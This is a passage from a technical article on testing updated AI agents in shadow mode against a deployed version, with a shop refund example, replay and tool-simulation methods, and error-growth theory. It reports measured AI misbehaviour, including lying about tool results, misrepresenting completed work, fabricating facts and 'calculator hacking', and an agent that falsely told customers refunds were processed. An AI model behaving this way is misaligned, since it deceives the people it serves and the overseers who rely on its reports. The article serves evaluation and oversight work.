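The candidate can use the reply to the incumbent's call only as long as the two calls match. If the candidate requests a refund of 8 euros and the incumbent requested a different amount, the incumbent's confirmation is for the wrong refund. Mvedsua would terminate the candidate here, and the comparison would cover the case only up to that point. To see how the candidate would continue, the shop has to get a reply from another source, and from then on the two versions work from different histories.

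Some tools for testing agents reuse recorded results without comparing the arguments of the calls. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent's run and replays it with some parts running new code and the rest supplied from the recording. It looks up each result by the tool's name and the number of times that tool has been called, so the third call to a tool gets that tool's third recorded result. It raises an error if the agent calls a tool more or fewer times than in the recording, but it doesn't detect changes in the order of calls to different tools. If the refund tool's reply came from the recording, a candidate that requested a refund of 8 euros could get the recorded confirmation for 80, and the tester would need a separate check on the amount.

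Reused results also hide changes to the tools. Chawla and Koul recorded six small incidents, including a refund whose amount came from the order number, and wrote a corrected version of each tool. They then introduced 192 small faults into the corrected tools. Tests that ran the tool's code detected 51 of these faults, including every one that let the recorded unsafe action through. Tests that took every result from the record detected none, because the tool never ran. The benchmark is small and simulates the models, but this second result follows from the test design. If the shop's update is a new refund tool, passing on the old tool's results leaves the new one untested. Chawla and Koul advise running a destructive tool only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage.

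### When two tool calls count as the same

Most system calls have arguments that a program can compare exactly, but tool calls often include text that a model has written, such as an email or the reason for a refund. The shop would count nearly every email as a divergence if it required identical arguments, and would treat refunds of 8 and 80 euros as a match if it compared only tool names.

*GraphACM* (2026), which estimates an agent's uncertainty from the consistency of its actions, compared matching actions by name alone with matching them by name and arguments. Across three benchmarks, the average score was 0.811 with arguments and 0.794 without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Arguments helped in the two benchmarks with few commands. In one of them, "go to" made up 41–60% of the steps, so the name alone gave little information about the agent's decision. In the third, which has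 about 200 distinct functions, names alone did slightly better, perhaps because strict matching treats trivial differences in arguments as disagreements. The shop's agent has only three tools, so matching its calls would require the arguments.

A looser definition can compare what the calls achieve. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) has a model judge whether two calls use the same tool, have equivalent values, such as "NYC" and "New York", and produce the same result for the user. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) identifies an action by its goal, its main output, the change it makes and its preconditions. It ignores the wording and the object being changed, so refunds of two different orders are the same action. This definition is useful for comparing how two agents work through a case, but not for deciding whether to reuse a result,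 since the confirmation for one order doesn't apply to another.

A shadow run has to answer two separate questions about each pair of calls: whether the incumbent's result is a truthful reply to the candidate, and whether the two calls would have done the same thing. The answers can differ:

| Incumbent's call | Candidate's call | Does the result fit? | Same effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 80 euros, reason "parcel lost" | Refund 80 euros, reason "lost by carrier" | Yes, unless it repeats the reason | Yes |
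| Refund 80 euros | Refund 8 euros | No | No |
| Email confirming 80 euros | Email confirming 80 euros in other words | Yes | Yes |
| Email confirming 80 euros | Email confirming 8 euros | Yes | No |
| Search the help pages for "lost parcel" | Search the help pages for "refund rules" | No | Yes, neither changes anything |

The two emails with different amounts are the most dangerous pair. The reply "sent" fits both emails, so the run continues, and only comparing the texts reveals the mistake. Searches have the opposite problem, since neither call changes anything but a small difference in wording can bring up different pages.

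For the texts themselves, the method in *TACT-Bench* (2026) would suit the shop. It compares structured fields exactly and uses a model only for free text, such as a description of damage. On 100 pairs of descriptions, the model agreed with human annotators 91% of the time on average. That is good enough to find patterns across many cases, but a person should still check any email that a decision depends on.

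Exact comparison should also come before a model judge because judges make mistakes even on identical calls. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), GPT-4.1 labelled 2.3% of 1,602 pairs with the same tool and arguments as contradictory. It gave the same label to 93.9% of pairs with the same tool and different arguments, so a judge isn't necessarily much more lenient than an exact match.

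### Live read-only access

When the candidate makes a lookup that the incumbent didn't make, there is no result to reuse, but the operator can send the call to the live system through a read-only account. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built a platform that tests ordinary services by running copies of production requests with read-only access. For agents, *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) rejects live tools for large-scale testing because of rate limits, the risk of changing customers' data and the frequent lack of isolated test environments. Read-only access removes the risk to the data but doesn't solve the other two problems.

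Letting the candidate read the live database also introduces a timing problem. Suppose the candidate starts a minute after the incumbent and looks up a customer's order. The incumbent has already issued the refund, so the order is marked "refunded". The candidate reasonably tells the customer that her money is on its way and requests no refund. In the log, the candidate appears to have missed the refund, although it might have requested one if it had seen the record a minute earlier.

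The candidate's own blocked calls can also lead it to repeat a request. If the incumbent refuses a refund, but the candidate requests it and gets a placeholder response reporting success, the live record still shows no refund. A candidate that checks the record will find that the refund failed and may request it again. The log then contains two refund requests from an agent that would have made only one if its first call had been carried out.

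The operator can reduce the first problem by using recorded results wherever the calls match and live access only for the rest. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the model that simulates tools has access to both recorded results and read-only services. But a live lookup returns the present state of the system. The longer the candidate runs behind the incumbent, the more the live results will differ from what the candidate would have seen at the time.

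### Agents that companies have run in shadow mode

Fin, the company behind the customer-service agent of the same name, replays a few thousand past conversations through the production version and the candidate. It argues that both receive exactly the same inputs, so the change must have caused any difference in the output. That claim is too strong for a single conversation, since Fin also points out that one version can give two different answers to the same question. The claim is more reasonable for averages over thousands of conversations.

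In 2024, Fin tried giving its agent the whole conversation instead of a summary. A model that checks answers for unsupported claims flagged a problem: the agent had begun to promise things it couldn't do, such as telling customers it had already processed their refunds. Fin blocked the release and spent about two months on a better version. The fault was in the text, so Fin could find it without running any tool. With a refund tool whose placeholder always reported success, the same claim would have looked true.

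Fin also runs some changes on live traffic "dark at 0%", meaning they execute but no customer sees the output. It uses these runs to check for errors and delays before a canary release that starts at 1% of traffic. To find out how customers react, it relies on A/B tests, which give the new version to part of the live traffic. A replay can't show this, because the customer's next message is a reply to what the old version wrote.

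Adaptive uses shadow mode for agents that process customers' documents. According to Adaptive, each incoming email goes to production and to a shadow environment at the same time, where agents run the newest prompts and models. The company copies the shadow agents' results to a data warehouse every hour and refreshes the shadow database every night, so differences between the production and shadow databases can build up for at most a day.

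*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a trial of a checker that looks for made-up content in an agent's output. Shadow mode suits a checker well because a checker only gives a verdict and needs no reply. On its first run in shadow mode, the checker wrongly flagged star ratings for repeating, which they are supposed to do. The false alarm would have recurred every day, but the developers fixed it within hours of finding it. The checker then ran for 26 days without an alarm, which is evidence that it rarely raises false alarms but doesn't show that it would catch a real fault.

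The incumbent can also be a person. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running high-risk features in shadow mode alongside existing clinical or research work. Azul Interactiv, a small vendor, reports doing something similar with an agent that names and files documents for a firm. On the first day, the agent had no write permission and only proposed what it would do with each of 186 documents. The staff worked as usual, reviewed the proposals at the end of the day and said that 91% matched what they would have done.

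This is weak evidence, since it comes from the seller and covers one day. The staff also saw the agent's proposals before giving their own answers, which may have made them more likely to agree. Filing is also an easy case for shadow mode, because the agent can decide where a document belongs without seeing the result of filing it. If people handled the shop's refunds, the agent could still propose the refund, but it would need a confirmation number before it could write the email.

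## How small disagreements grow over a long task

When the candidate chooses a different action from the incumbent, the operator can either reset the candidate, by discarding its choice, giving it the incumbent's history and asking for the next action, or let it continue from its own choice. Resetting breaks the second premise, because the candidate no longer gets the inputs it would get if it were in charge. If the candidate continues from its own choice, somebody has to supply those inputs.

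### Resetting the candidate or letting it run on

Suppose the refund candidate is more cautious than the incumbent and wants a signed statement from the customer before it pays anything out. With a reset at every step, the headphones case goes like this:

1. Both versions look up the order.
2. The incumbent refunds 80 euros. The candidate emails the customer to ask for a signed statement that the parcel never came.
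3. The operator discards that email and gives the candidate the incumbent's history, which now includes a refund and its confirmation number. Both versions email the number to the customer.
4. Both versions write a closing reply.

The log shows agreement on three of the four steps. If the candidate had been in charge, it would have left the customer waiting for her money until she sent the statement, and it would not have written the step 3 email when it did.

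Resets still have a large practical advantage, because every result in the history is real. Resets show whether the candidate would make the same choice as the incumbent in the same situation. They may also make the versions look more alike than they are, since the candidate reads a long record of the incumbent's work before each choice and may imitate it. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026), a study of switching models mid-task, notes that the second model inherits the first one's style in this way.

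Letting the candidate keep running measures its behaviour over the whole task, but requires replies that nobody has observed. The customer never received the request for a statement, so the shop has no record of whether she would sign it, argue or give up. Pan makes the same point about chat assistants in *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing*.

### From single choices to whole tasks

Let ε be the share of steps on which the candidate disagrees with the incumbent when given the incumbent's history, and let T be the number of steps in a task. Assume that tools and customers respond to an action in the same way whichever version takes it. Until the first disagreement, both versions take the same actions and see the same results, so the first disagreement always arises on one of the incumbent's histories. The chance that it comes at a particular step is therefore at most the disagreement rate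 at that step. Adding these chances over all T steps shows that the chance of any disagreement during the task is at most Tε.

Suppose each step has a loss between 0, if all goes well, and 1. Leaving the incumbent's path can then add at most T to a task's total loss. Since the probability of leaving the path is at most Tε, the expected extra loss is at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed this quadratic growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* for programs that learn to act from an expert's demonstrations. The expert corresponds to the incumbent. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the theorem and point out that growth this fast can occur, citing an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one output at a time. If the program always receives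 the correct previous output and errs 1% of the time, it makes one mistake in 100 outputs. If it has to build on its own outputs, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes, because each mistake carries over until another cancels it.

The bound Tε holds however the disagreements fall. If they are independent and equally likely at every step, the exact chance of leaving the path is 1 − (1 − ε)^T:

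| Disagreement per step | 4 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

If disagreements were independent, an agent that agrees with the incumbent on 99% of its steps would leave the incumbent's path in almost two out of three 100-step tasks. Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent, though. The same 1% rate, which averages one disagreement per task, could come from one disagreement in every task, so that every task leaves the path, or from 100 disagreements in one task out of 100, so that only 1% of tasks do. An operator can tell these situations apart by also counting the tasks with at least one disagreement.

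A very low disagreement rate is useful evidence. At 0.01%, a candidate leaves the path in at most 1% of 100-step tasks, and its expected extra cost is at most 1 out of a possible 100, whatever it does after leaving. At 1%, the bound on the extra cost is 100, the maximum for such a task, so we can't tell from the rate whether the candidate is better than the incumbent, about as good or far worse.

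Losses grow more slowly if mistakes are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues consider what happens if the learner takes one different action and the expert then takes over. If this never raises the total loss by more than u, the learner's expected extra loss is at most uTε, where T is the length of the task and ε is the disagreement rate on the histories that the learner itself reaches. This bound grows only in proportion to T as long as u stays fixed. A clumsy sentence in an email has a small u, while a refund to the wrong customer has a large one. A shadow run with resets doesn't measure ε, however, because it doesn't follow the histories that the learner would reach.

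Later theory gives stronger guarantees for some training methods. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses learners that train on the probability they give to each of the expert's actions, rather than on a count of mismatches. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, its bound on how far the learner's whole trajectories differ from the expert's includes the number of demonstrations but not the length of the task. This could reassure a shop that trained its candidate to copy the incumbent this way. It doesn't help with a new model from an AI company, because nobody trained that model to copy the incumbent and the shop has measured only its mismatch rate.

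### Situations that only the candidate would reach

Disagreement isn't always harmful, so the operator wants to know how much better or worse the candidate would do. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives an exact expression for this difference, now called the performance difference lemma.

The lemma uses a quantity called the advantage. Take a situation s and an action a. The advantage A(s, a) is the value of taking a and then letting the incumbent finish the task, minus the value of letting the incumbent handle everything from s onwards. It is positive if a improves on what the incumbent would have done. For a task of T steps, the lemma reads:

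value of candidate − value of incumbent = the expected sum of A(s₁, a₁) + A(s₂, a₂) + … + A(s_T, a_T)

The situations and actions on the right are those that arise when the candidate performs the task. Kakade and Langford state the lemma for tasks without a fixed end, in which later rewards count for less, but the idea is the same.

One way to see why it holds is to imagine a series of runs in which the candidate starts the task and the incumbent finishes it. In the first run, the incumbent does everything. In the second, the candidate takes one step before handing over, in the third it takes two, and so on until it does the whole task. Each time the handover moves one step later, the expected result changes by the advantage of one more candidate action, taken in a situation the candidate has reached. These changes add up to the full difference in expected result between the two versions.

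A shadow run with resets uses the incumbent's situations instead, and the result can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the candidate writes clearer emails than the incumbent, which saves the shop 1 euro per case. In 1% of cases it also mistypes the order number, and the payment provider refuses the refund. The refusal itself does no harm, because the incumbent would correct the number if it took over. But the candidate responds to a refusal by giving the customer a 300-euro voucher. The incumbent never mistypes the number, so its histories contain no such refusals, and the shadow run suggests a gain of 1 euro per case. If the candidate were in charge, the shop would lose about 2 euros per case, because the vouchers would cost an average of 3 euros per case.

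Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. They also show that a positive average over the old version's situations guarantees an improvement if the new version makes only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the decisions and the old version makes the rest. The system then stays close to the situations in the sample. If the new version makes every decision, performance can fall sharply. A canary release doesn't have the same protection, because the new version handles a small share of the cases but usually makes every decision in them.

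### Agents that took a different turn

How quickly agents separate depends on the task. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites. At each step the agent chose from a list of possible clicks and entries. The researchers removed its first choice from the list and ran it again. At the next step, the two runs made the same choice in only 28.1% of pairs, and the pages they had reached had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means the same set of words. Two steps later the overlap had risen to 0.67, so some runs may have returned to similar pages. The researchers forced the first change and did no rerun without one, so the experiment doesn't show how much the runs would have differed by chance.

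Gonuguntla's experiment has that control. The agents were two models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, that repair faults in real software by typing commands. The experiment had four steps:

1. One model worked on a fault until it stopped.
2. The software rebuilt the working environment as it had been 30% or 70% of the way through, by running the recorded commands again in a fresh copy. Return codes, which show whether a command succeeded, matched the originals in 99.99% of cases.
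3. The other model received the record up to that point and continued.
4. In a separate copy, the original model also continued from the same point, to show how much a run changes without a switch.

The table shows what share of the original run's remaining steps came before the first difference. After that point, a test that relied on the recording would give the agent results from a situation it was no longer in.

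| Original model | Point of switch | Other model continues | Same model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 30% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Smaller | 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Larger | 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Larger | 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

After an early switch, about three quarters of the runs differed at the first action. The larger model differed from its own earlier run at that point only 5.6% of the time, and the smaller one 35.2%. Some of these differences are probably trivial, because the comparison required identical command text and would count two ways of listing the same folder as different. Even so, the new model's later steps would depend on results that the recording doesn't contain.

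Gonuguntla also tested whether the recordings could predict the outcome of a switch. The prediction for each switched run was the second model's result when it worked on the same fault alone. This method missed all three actual successes and predicted two that didn't happen. Five cases are very few, and the models solved at most 3% of the faults when they worked alone, so the experiment is much stronger evidence about paths than about outcomes.

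A candidate can also look worse on single choices but do better over the whole task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a small model before and after training that rewarded it for completing tasks. They gave both versions the same situations, drawn equally from the two versions' runs, and sampled 16 actions from each. The trained version chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a game about crossing a frozen lake, but it completed more tasks when given enough turns.

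The trained version was better at recovering from mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the choice, it chose better than the untrained version in 67.3% of coding situations and 65.7% of game situations. It then completed 38.5% of these coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained version. A shop whose incumbent seldom makes mistakes would have few such situations in its logs. The shop might reject this candidate for being slightly worse at routine choices and never see how it handles a refused refund.

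### What driving research found

Researchers on self-driving cars have compared open-loop and closed-loop tests for years. In open-loop tests, a driving program predicts what a human driver did at each moment of a recording, so every prediction starts from the human's position on the road. In closed-loop tests, usually in a simulator, the program steers, so each decision starts from wherever its earlier steering put the car.

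Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained a range of models and measured both their prediction error and how well they drove. Average prediction error was only weakly related to driving quality, and two models with the same error could drive very differently. The pattern of errors matters as well as their size, but an average reflects only their size. Small errors that alternate between left and right make a car wobble around its course, while a steady error to one side eventually causes a crash.

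They also found ways to improve the open-loop test. Predictions from side-facing cameras were a better guide to driving performance than predictions from the forward camera alone, perhaps because a sideways view resembles what a car sees after it has drifted off course. The shop could similarly add histories with a refused refund or a wrong order number to its comparison, even if the incumbent rarely produces them.

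Later results point the same way. Dauner and colleagues reported that the winner of the open-loop ranking in a 2023 competition for driving planners did poorly in closed-loop tests. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for newer planners. Among seven of them, the rank correlation between distance from the human's path and driving score was −0.36, whereas a useful error measure would have a value near −1. The planner that stayed closest to the human's path had the second-worst driving score. With seven planners, the correlation could easily be due to chance.

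A different open-loop score did much better. It checks whether a planned path follows rules, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress, and ignores how closely the path matches the human's. Its rank correlation with driving score was 0.90 across eight planners. One very cautious planner ranked third on the rule-based score but fifth when it drove, because the closed-loop test penalised it for going too slowly.

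Wang and colleagues also cite a finding by the self-driving taxi company Waymo that open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures well among models of the same design but not across designs. If the same is true of AI agents, agreement with the incumbent would better predict how an update performs when it rewords an instruction than when it switches to another company's model. Nobody seems to have tested this.

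The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as supporting evidence only, because they can't measure how errors accumulate or whether the system recovers. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends pairing a test on real recordings with one in which the surroundings react. It adds that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives.

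### How often a version disagrees with itself

The third premise requires the operator to separate meaningful differences from noise. In the web applications that Groš and colleagues tested, the noise was in details such as tokens and timestamps. With agents, the choices themselves vary, because a language model usually picks each word at random from a range of likely ones. Two copies of the incumbent may therefore handle the same complaint differently. The operator can't list the differences to ignore, but can measure how often the two copies differ.

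Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero doesn't reliably remove it. When Gonuguntla ran both models at zero, the larger model's repeat runs still differed from the original about half the time, and the smaller model's more than 90% of the time. Gonuguntla attributes the gap to how the models ran on the hardware, in different compressed formats, although the models also differed in size. A shop therefore has to measure the baseline on its own set-up.

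Most of these chance differences may not affect the result. In Gonuguntla's experiment, none of the 359 same-model continuations changed whether the agent solved the fault, while five of those that switched models did. The agent solved so few faults that a change was unlikely in either group, but the contrast suggests that actions differ far more often than results do.

A single baseline rate can also mislead. Suppose that, for a lost parcel, the incumbent refunds at once in 90% of runs and offers a replacement first in the other 10%. Two copies of the incumbent then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), while a candidate that always refunds at once disagrees with the incumbent only 10% of the time. Now suppose the candidate does something the incumbent never does on the 5% of orders paid for with gift cards. The overall disagreement rate rises to 14.5%, still below the 18% baseline,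 so the operator may miss a serious fault.

It is safer to sample both versions several times on the same history and compare how often they take each action within each kind of case. With resets, this takes fairly little work because the operator doesn't have to run any of the sampled actions.

Measuring the effect of a difference on the result takes more work. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, developed a method for this while testing whether models can find and repair another agent's mistake. The agents work in a simulated online shop, where they issue refunds, send emails and adjust stock. The method has four steps:

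1. Restore the simulated shop to its exact state before a chosen step, and check that every earlier call returns the same result as before.
2. Carry out the proposed replacement action and let the original agent finish the task, five times.
3. Do the same with the agent's original action. This is the placebo.
4. Subtract the placebo's success rate from that of the replacement.

The 62 failed runs in the benchmark were ones in which the agent had failed repeatedly. As a placebo, Canale and Soulis restarted them at a random step with the original action, and the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, a useless repair would have seemed to work in more than a quarter of attempts.

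In one run, the agent had sent a customer a faulty email about compensation for late deliveries. Several models proposed a corrected email. The agent succeeded in all five continuations with a corrected email, compared with one of five with the original. Another model proposed changing the refund made one step earlier, from 2.66 to 12.26 euros. The agent failed in all five continuations with that change, but succeeded in three of five with the original refund.

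This subtraction estimates the advantage in Kakade and Langford's lemma, since the original agent finishes the task after either action. At a divergence, the shop could compare the incumbent's action and the candidate's in the same way if it had a restorable copy of its systems. Letting the candidate finish after its own action, as in Gonuguntla's switched runs, would show how the candidate itself would fare. Five continuations of each action are far too few to judge one disagreement, since the standard error of the difference is about 32 percentage points if both actions lead to success half the time. The results become useful when averaged over many disagreements.

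### When both actions are acceptable

Some disagreements remain after the operator allows for noise and for calls that differ only in wording. The versions may check the parcel and the order in a different sequence, or one may read the returns policy first. Neither version is wrong, so the operator needs a standard other than agreement with the incumbent.

If the versions can finish the task, the operator can compare their final results. The checker in *ReplayRCA* checks the final refunds to the cent, cancelled orders, stock levels and required emails, and accepts any route to the right result. If an agent refunds the wrong amount because it never read the policy, a repair can make it read the policy early or correct the amount later, and the checker accepts either. Scoring by agreement would have ranked the 13 models that proposed repairs quite differently. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step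 as most other models on 87% of the failures, more than any other model, but ranked eighth by results. Across all the models, the rank correlation between agreement and results was 0.43.

Comparing endings has limits too. A final record may not show that the agent asked a customer for her passport along the way. Some cases also have more than one good ending, such as a refund or replacement headphones, and whether both are acceptable depends on the shop's policy or a staff member's judgment.

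With resets, the operator has no ending to compare but can check whether an action moves the task forward. Gan (2026), in *Learning to Act with Task Progress*, trains small agents for simulated household tasks and notes that an action can differ from the expert's and still advance the task. Gan's software labels each decision with one of three stages: finding an object, processing it or delivering it. An agent that already holds the cup it has to heat should go to the microwave, because more searching is permitted but useless. The shop could use the stages of establishing the facts, settling the claim and informing the customer. Reading the policy before a refund would count as progress, but looking up the same order a third time would not.

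Rules can catch the more serious differences, such as a refund above the order's price or an email to the wrong address. They may miss excessive caution, as the example of the cautious driving planner shows. A candidate that demands a signed statement before every refund would never overpay anyone, so the shop also needs a limit on how long a customer with a valid claim has to wait.

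## Simulating the tool's reply with another model

Suppose the incumbent offers the customer replacement headphones and the candidate requests a refund instead. The shop has no refund result to return to the candidate, but a second language model can simulate one. The operator gives this simulator the candidate's call and some information about the tool, then passes its reply to the candidate as though it came from the tool. The candidate can then finish the case without any money moving. Its later actions are useful evidence only if the simulated reply is close to what the payment provider would have sent.

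### From ToolEmu to current simulators

*Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026), which trains agents entirely on simulated tools, gives example instructions for a simulator. The simulator first checks that the call is well formed, names an existing tool and includes the required arguments. If a check fails, as with an email that has no recipient, it returns an error message. If the call passes, it invents a result with the kind of specific data the real tool would return. For a refund, this might be a confirmation number in the provider's usual format. Unlike a fixed placeholder, the reply can depend on the history, so the simulator can refuse a second request to refund the same order.

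Ruan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 with ToolEmu, a system for finding dangerous behaviour in agents without building the tools. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools in 144 test cases, and took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for a real sandbox. Human reviewers accepted 68.8% of the failures it found as real risks. That rate is tolerable when searching for failures, because a person can discard the false alarms. It is less reassuring when deciding on promotion, where the serious mistake is to miss a failure, because the 68.8% doesn't measure how often the simulation does that.

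Some later simulators rely less on made-up replies. *Firefly* (2026) looks up each call in a store of recorded calls to real services. If a model judges that a recorded call means the same thing, the agent gets the recorded reply. Of the replies that reached agents, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones. A call unlike any in the store returns an error. This keeps false information out, but in a shadow run it would penalise a candidate for doing anything new. For example, a refund request would fail if nobody had made a similar one before.

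Rough replies may be good enough for some purposes. *Gecko* (2026) had a model judge whether agents had completed tasks in a function-calling benchmark. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both settings, so on this benchmark simulation led the judge to reject more successful runs but not to accept more failed ones.

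### Forecasting a release from past conversations

OpenAI has tried simulation on a much larger scale and compared its forecasts with what happened after release. The method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the deployed model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message.
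2. Have the candidate write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grader model count each known kind, using fixed instructions. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

This is much like a shadow run with a reset before every response, except that it uses logs instead of live traffic. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to false claims of having finished a task. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at its production results, and made the earlier forecasts in retrospect.

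The simplest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing method for this, called Challenging Prompts, tests a new model on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 categories. In those nine, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of the 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right for 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts for 16.

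Forecasts of the rates themselves had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the categories range from under 4 to over 300 cases per 100,000 responses. With differences this large, any forecast that puts common behaviours high and rare ones low will correlate well, so the correlation is weak evidence that the forecast rates are accurate.

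A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 misbehaves exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories and no better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. The categories with larger changes matter more, because an operator tests an update mainly to find out what it changes. However, nobody knows in advance which categories those are.

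Four of the categories show how uneven the forecasts were. The figures are cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The shop would care most about lying about tools, which includes misstating what a tool returned. GPT-5.4 lied about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. The simulation did much worse on calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Its forecast for that behavior was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.

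Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers know of in these deployments. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and their automated search would have found it before that model's release. This is encouraging, but it is one retrospective result about a fairly common behaviour, and such a search is bound to miss very rare ones.

### Separating errors of environment from errors of history

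A forecast can go wrong because the test set-up differs from production or because the old model's conversations differ from the ones the new model will have. The researchers separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations:

- **Environment error.** They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the result with its actual rate. The model and the histories match, so any gap beyond chance must come from the set-up.
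- **History error.** They ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations and compared the result with the run on its own. The model and the set-up match, so the gap comes from the histories.

The two errors can partly cancel, so a good forecast doesn't mean that both are small. In the worst forecasts, most of the error came from the environment. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between their software for generating responses and the production software. They have since corrected this difference.

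That factor of 2.5 is useful evidence about resets because it measures the effect of a model continuing another model's history instead of its own. The effect was only moderate in these chats, but it could be much larger for an agent like the shop's.

History error also grows when the conversations come from another source. Repeating the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 with recent OpenAI data to 2.44. Rates also often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to the system's instructions may explain part of that. Both results suggest using the most recent logs available.

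The shop can measure its environment error before it promotes a candidate. To do this, the shop runs the incumbent in the simulator on cases the incumbent has already handled, and checks whether it refunds, refuses and apologises about as often as it did in reality. Measuring history error takes longer because it requires real cases that the candidate has handled.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

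The ChatGPT forecasts needed only one response per conversation, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, many of which change files or contact other services. Recreating everything those calls depend on can be infeasible, and running them on live systems could do harm.

The OpenAI researchers therefore simulated the tools. They started from about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and another copy of GPT-5.4 wrote the tool replies. The simulator had four aids, each of which has a rough equivalent in the shop:

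| Aid | Use in the coding experiment | Equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Original trajectory | Gives identical calls identical results, adapts results for similar calls and reproduces outages | The incumbent's handling of the same case |
| Matching codebase | Lets the simulator run offline commands on the files as they were and return the real output | A copy of the order database from the start of the case |
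| Database of past calls | Shows what a tool's replies normally look like | Earlier refund requests with the provider's answers |
| Read-only services | Show what a network call would probably have returned | The provider's list of refunds already made |

In a test of realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the shared beginning of a run and two endings in random order, one real and one with simulated tools, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

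Over eight rounds, agents had rewritten the instructions for the simulator and the judge, improving the simulator's replies and then the judge's ability to spot them. That makes the result more convincing than a win over an untrained judge. However, the judge and the simulator were the same underlying model, so they may have had the same blind spots.

### A refund that the provider would have refused

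Looking real is a weaker property than being right. Suppose one of the shop's employees refunded the headphones this morning directly on the payment provider's website, and nobody updated the order record. The case then goes like this:

1. Both versions look up the order. It shows a lost parcel, a price of 80 euros and no refund.
2. The incumbent offers replacement headphones. The candidate requests a refund of 80 euros.
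3. The real provider would refuse, because it has already refunded this order. The simulator knows only the order record and the request, so it writes that the refund went through and adds a confirmation number.
4. The candidate emails the number to the customer and closes the case.

A judge comparing this confirmation with real ones would find nothing wrong with it, but the candidate never receives the refusal. If the candidate is the version that answers refusals with a 300-euro voucher, the log records an ordinary refund where the shop would have lost 300 euros.

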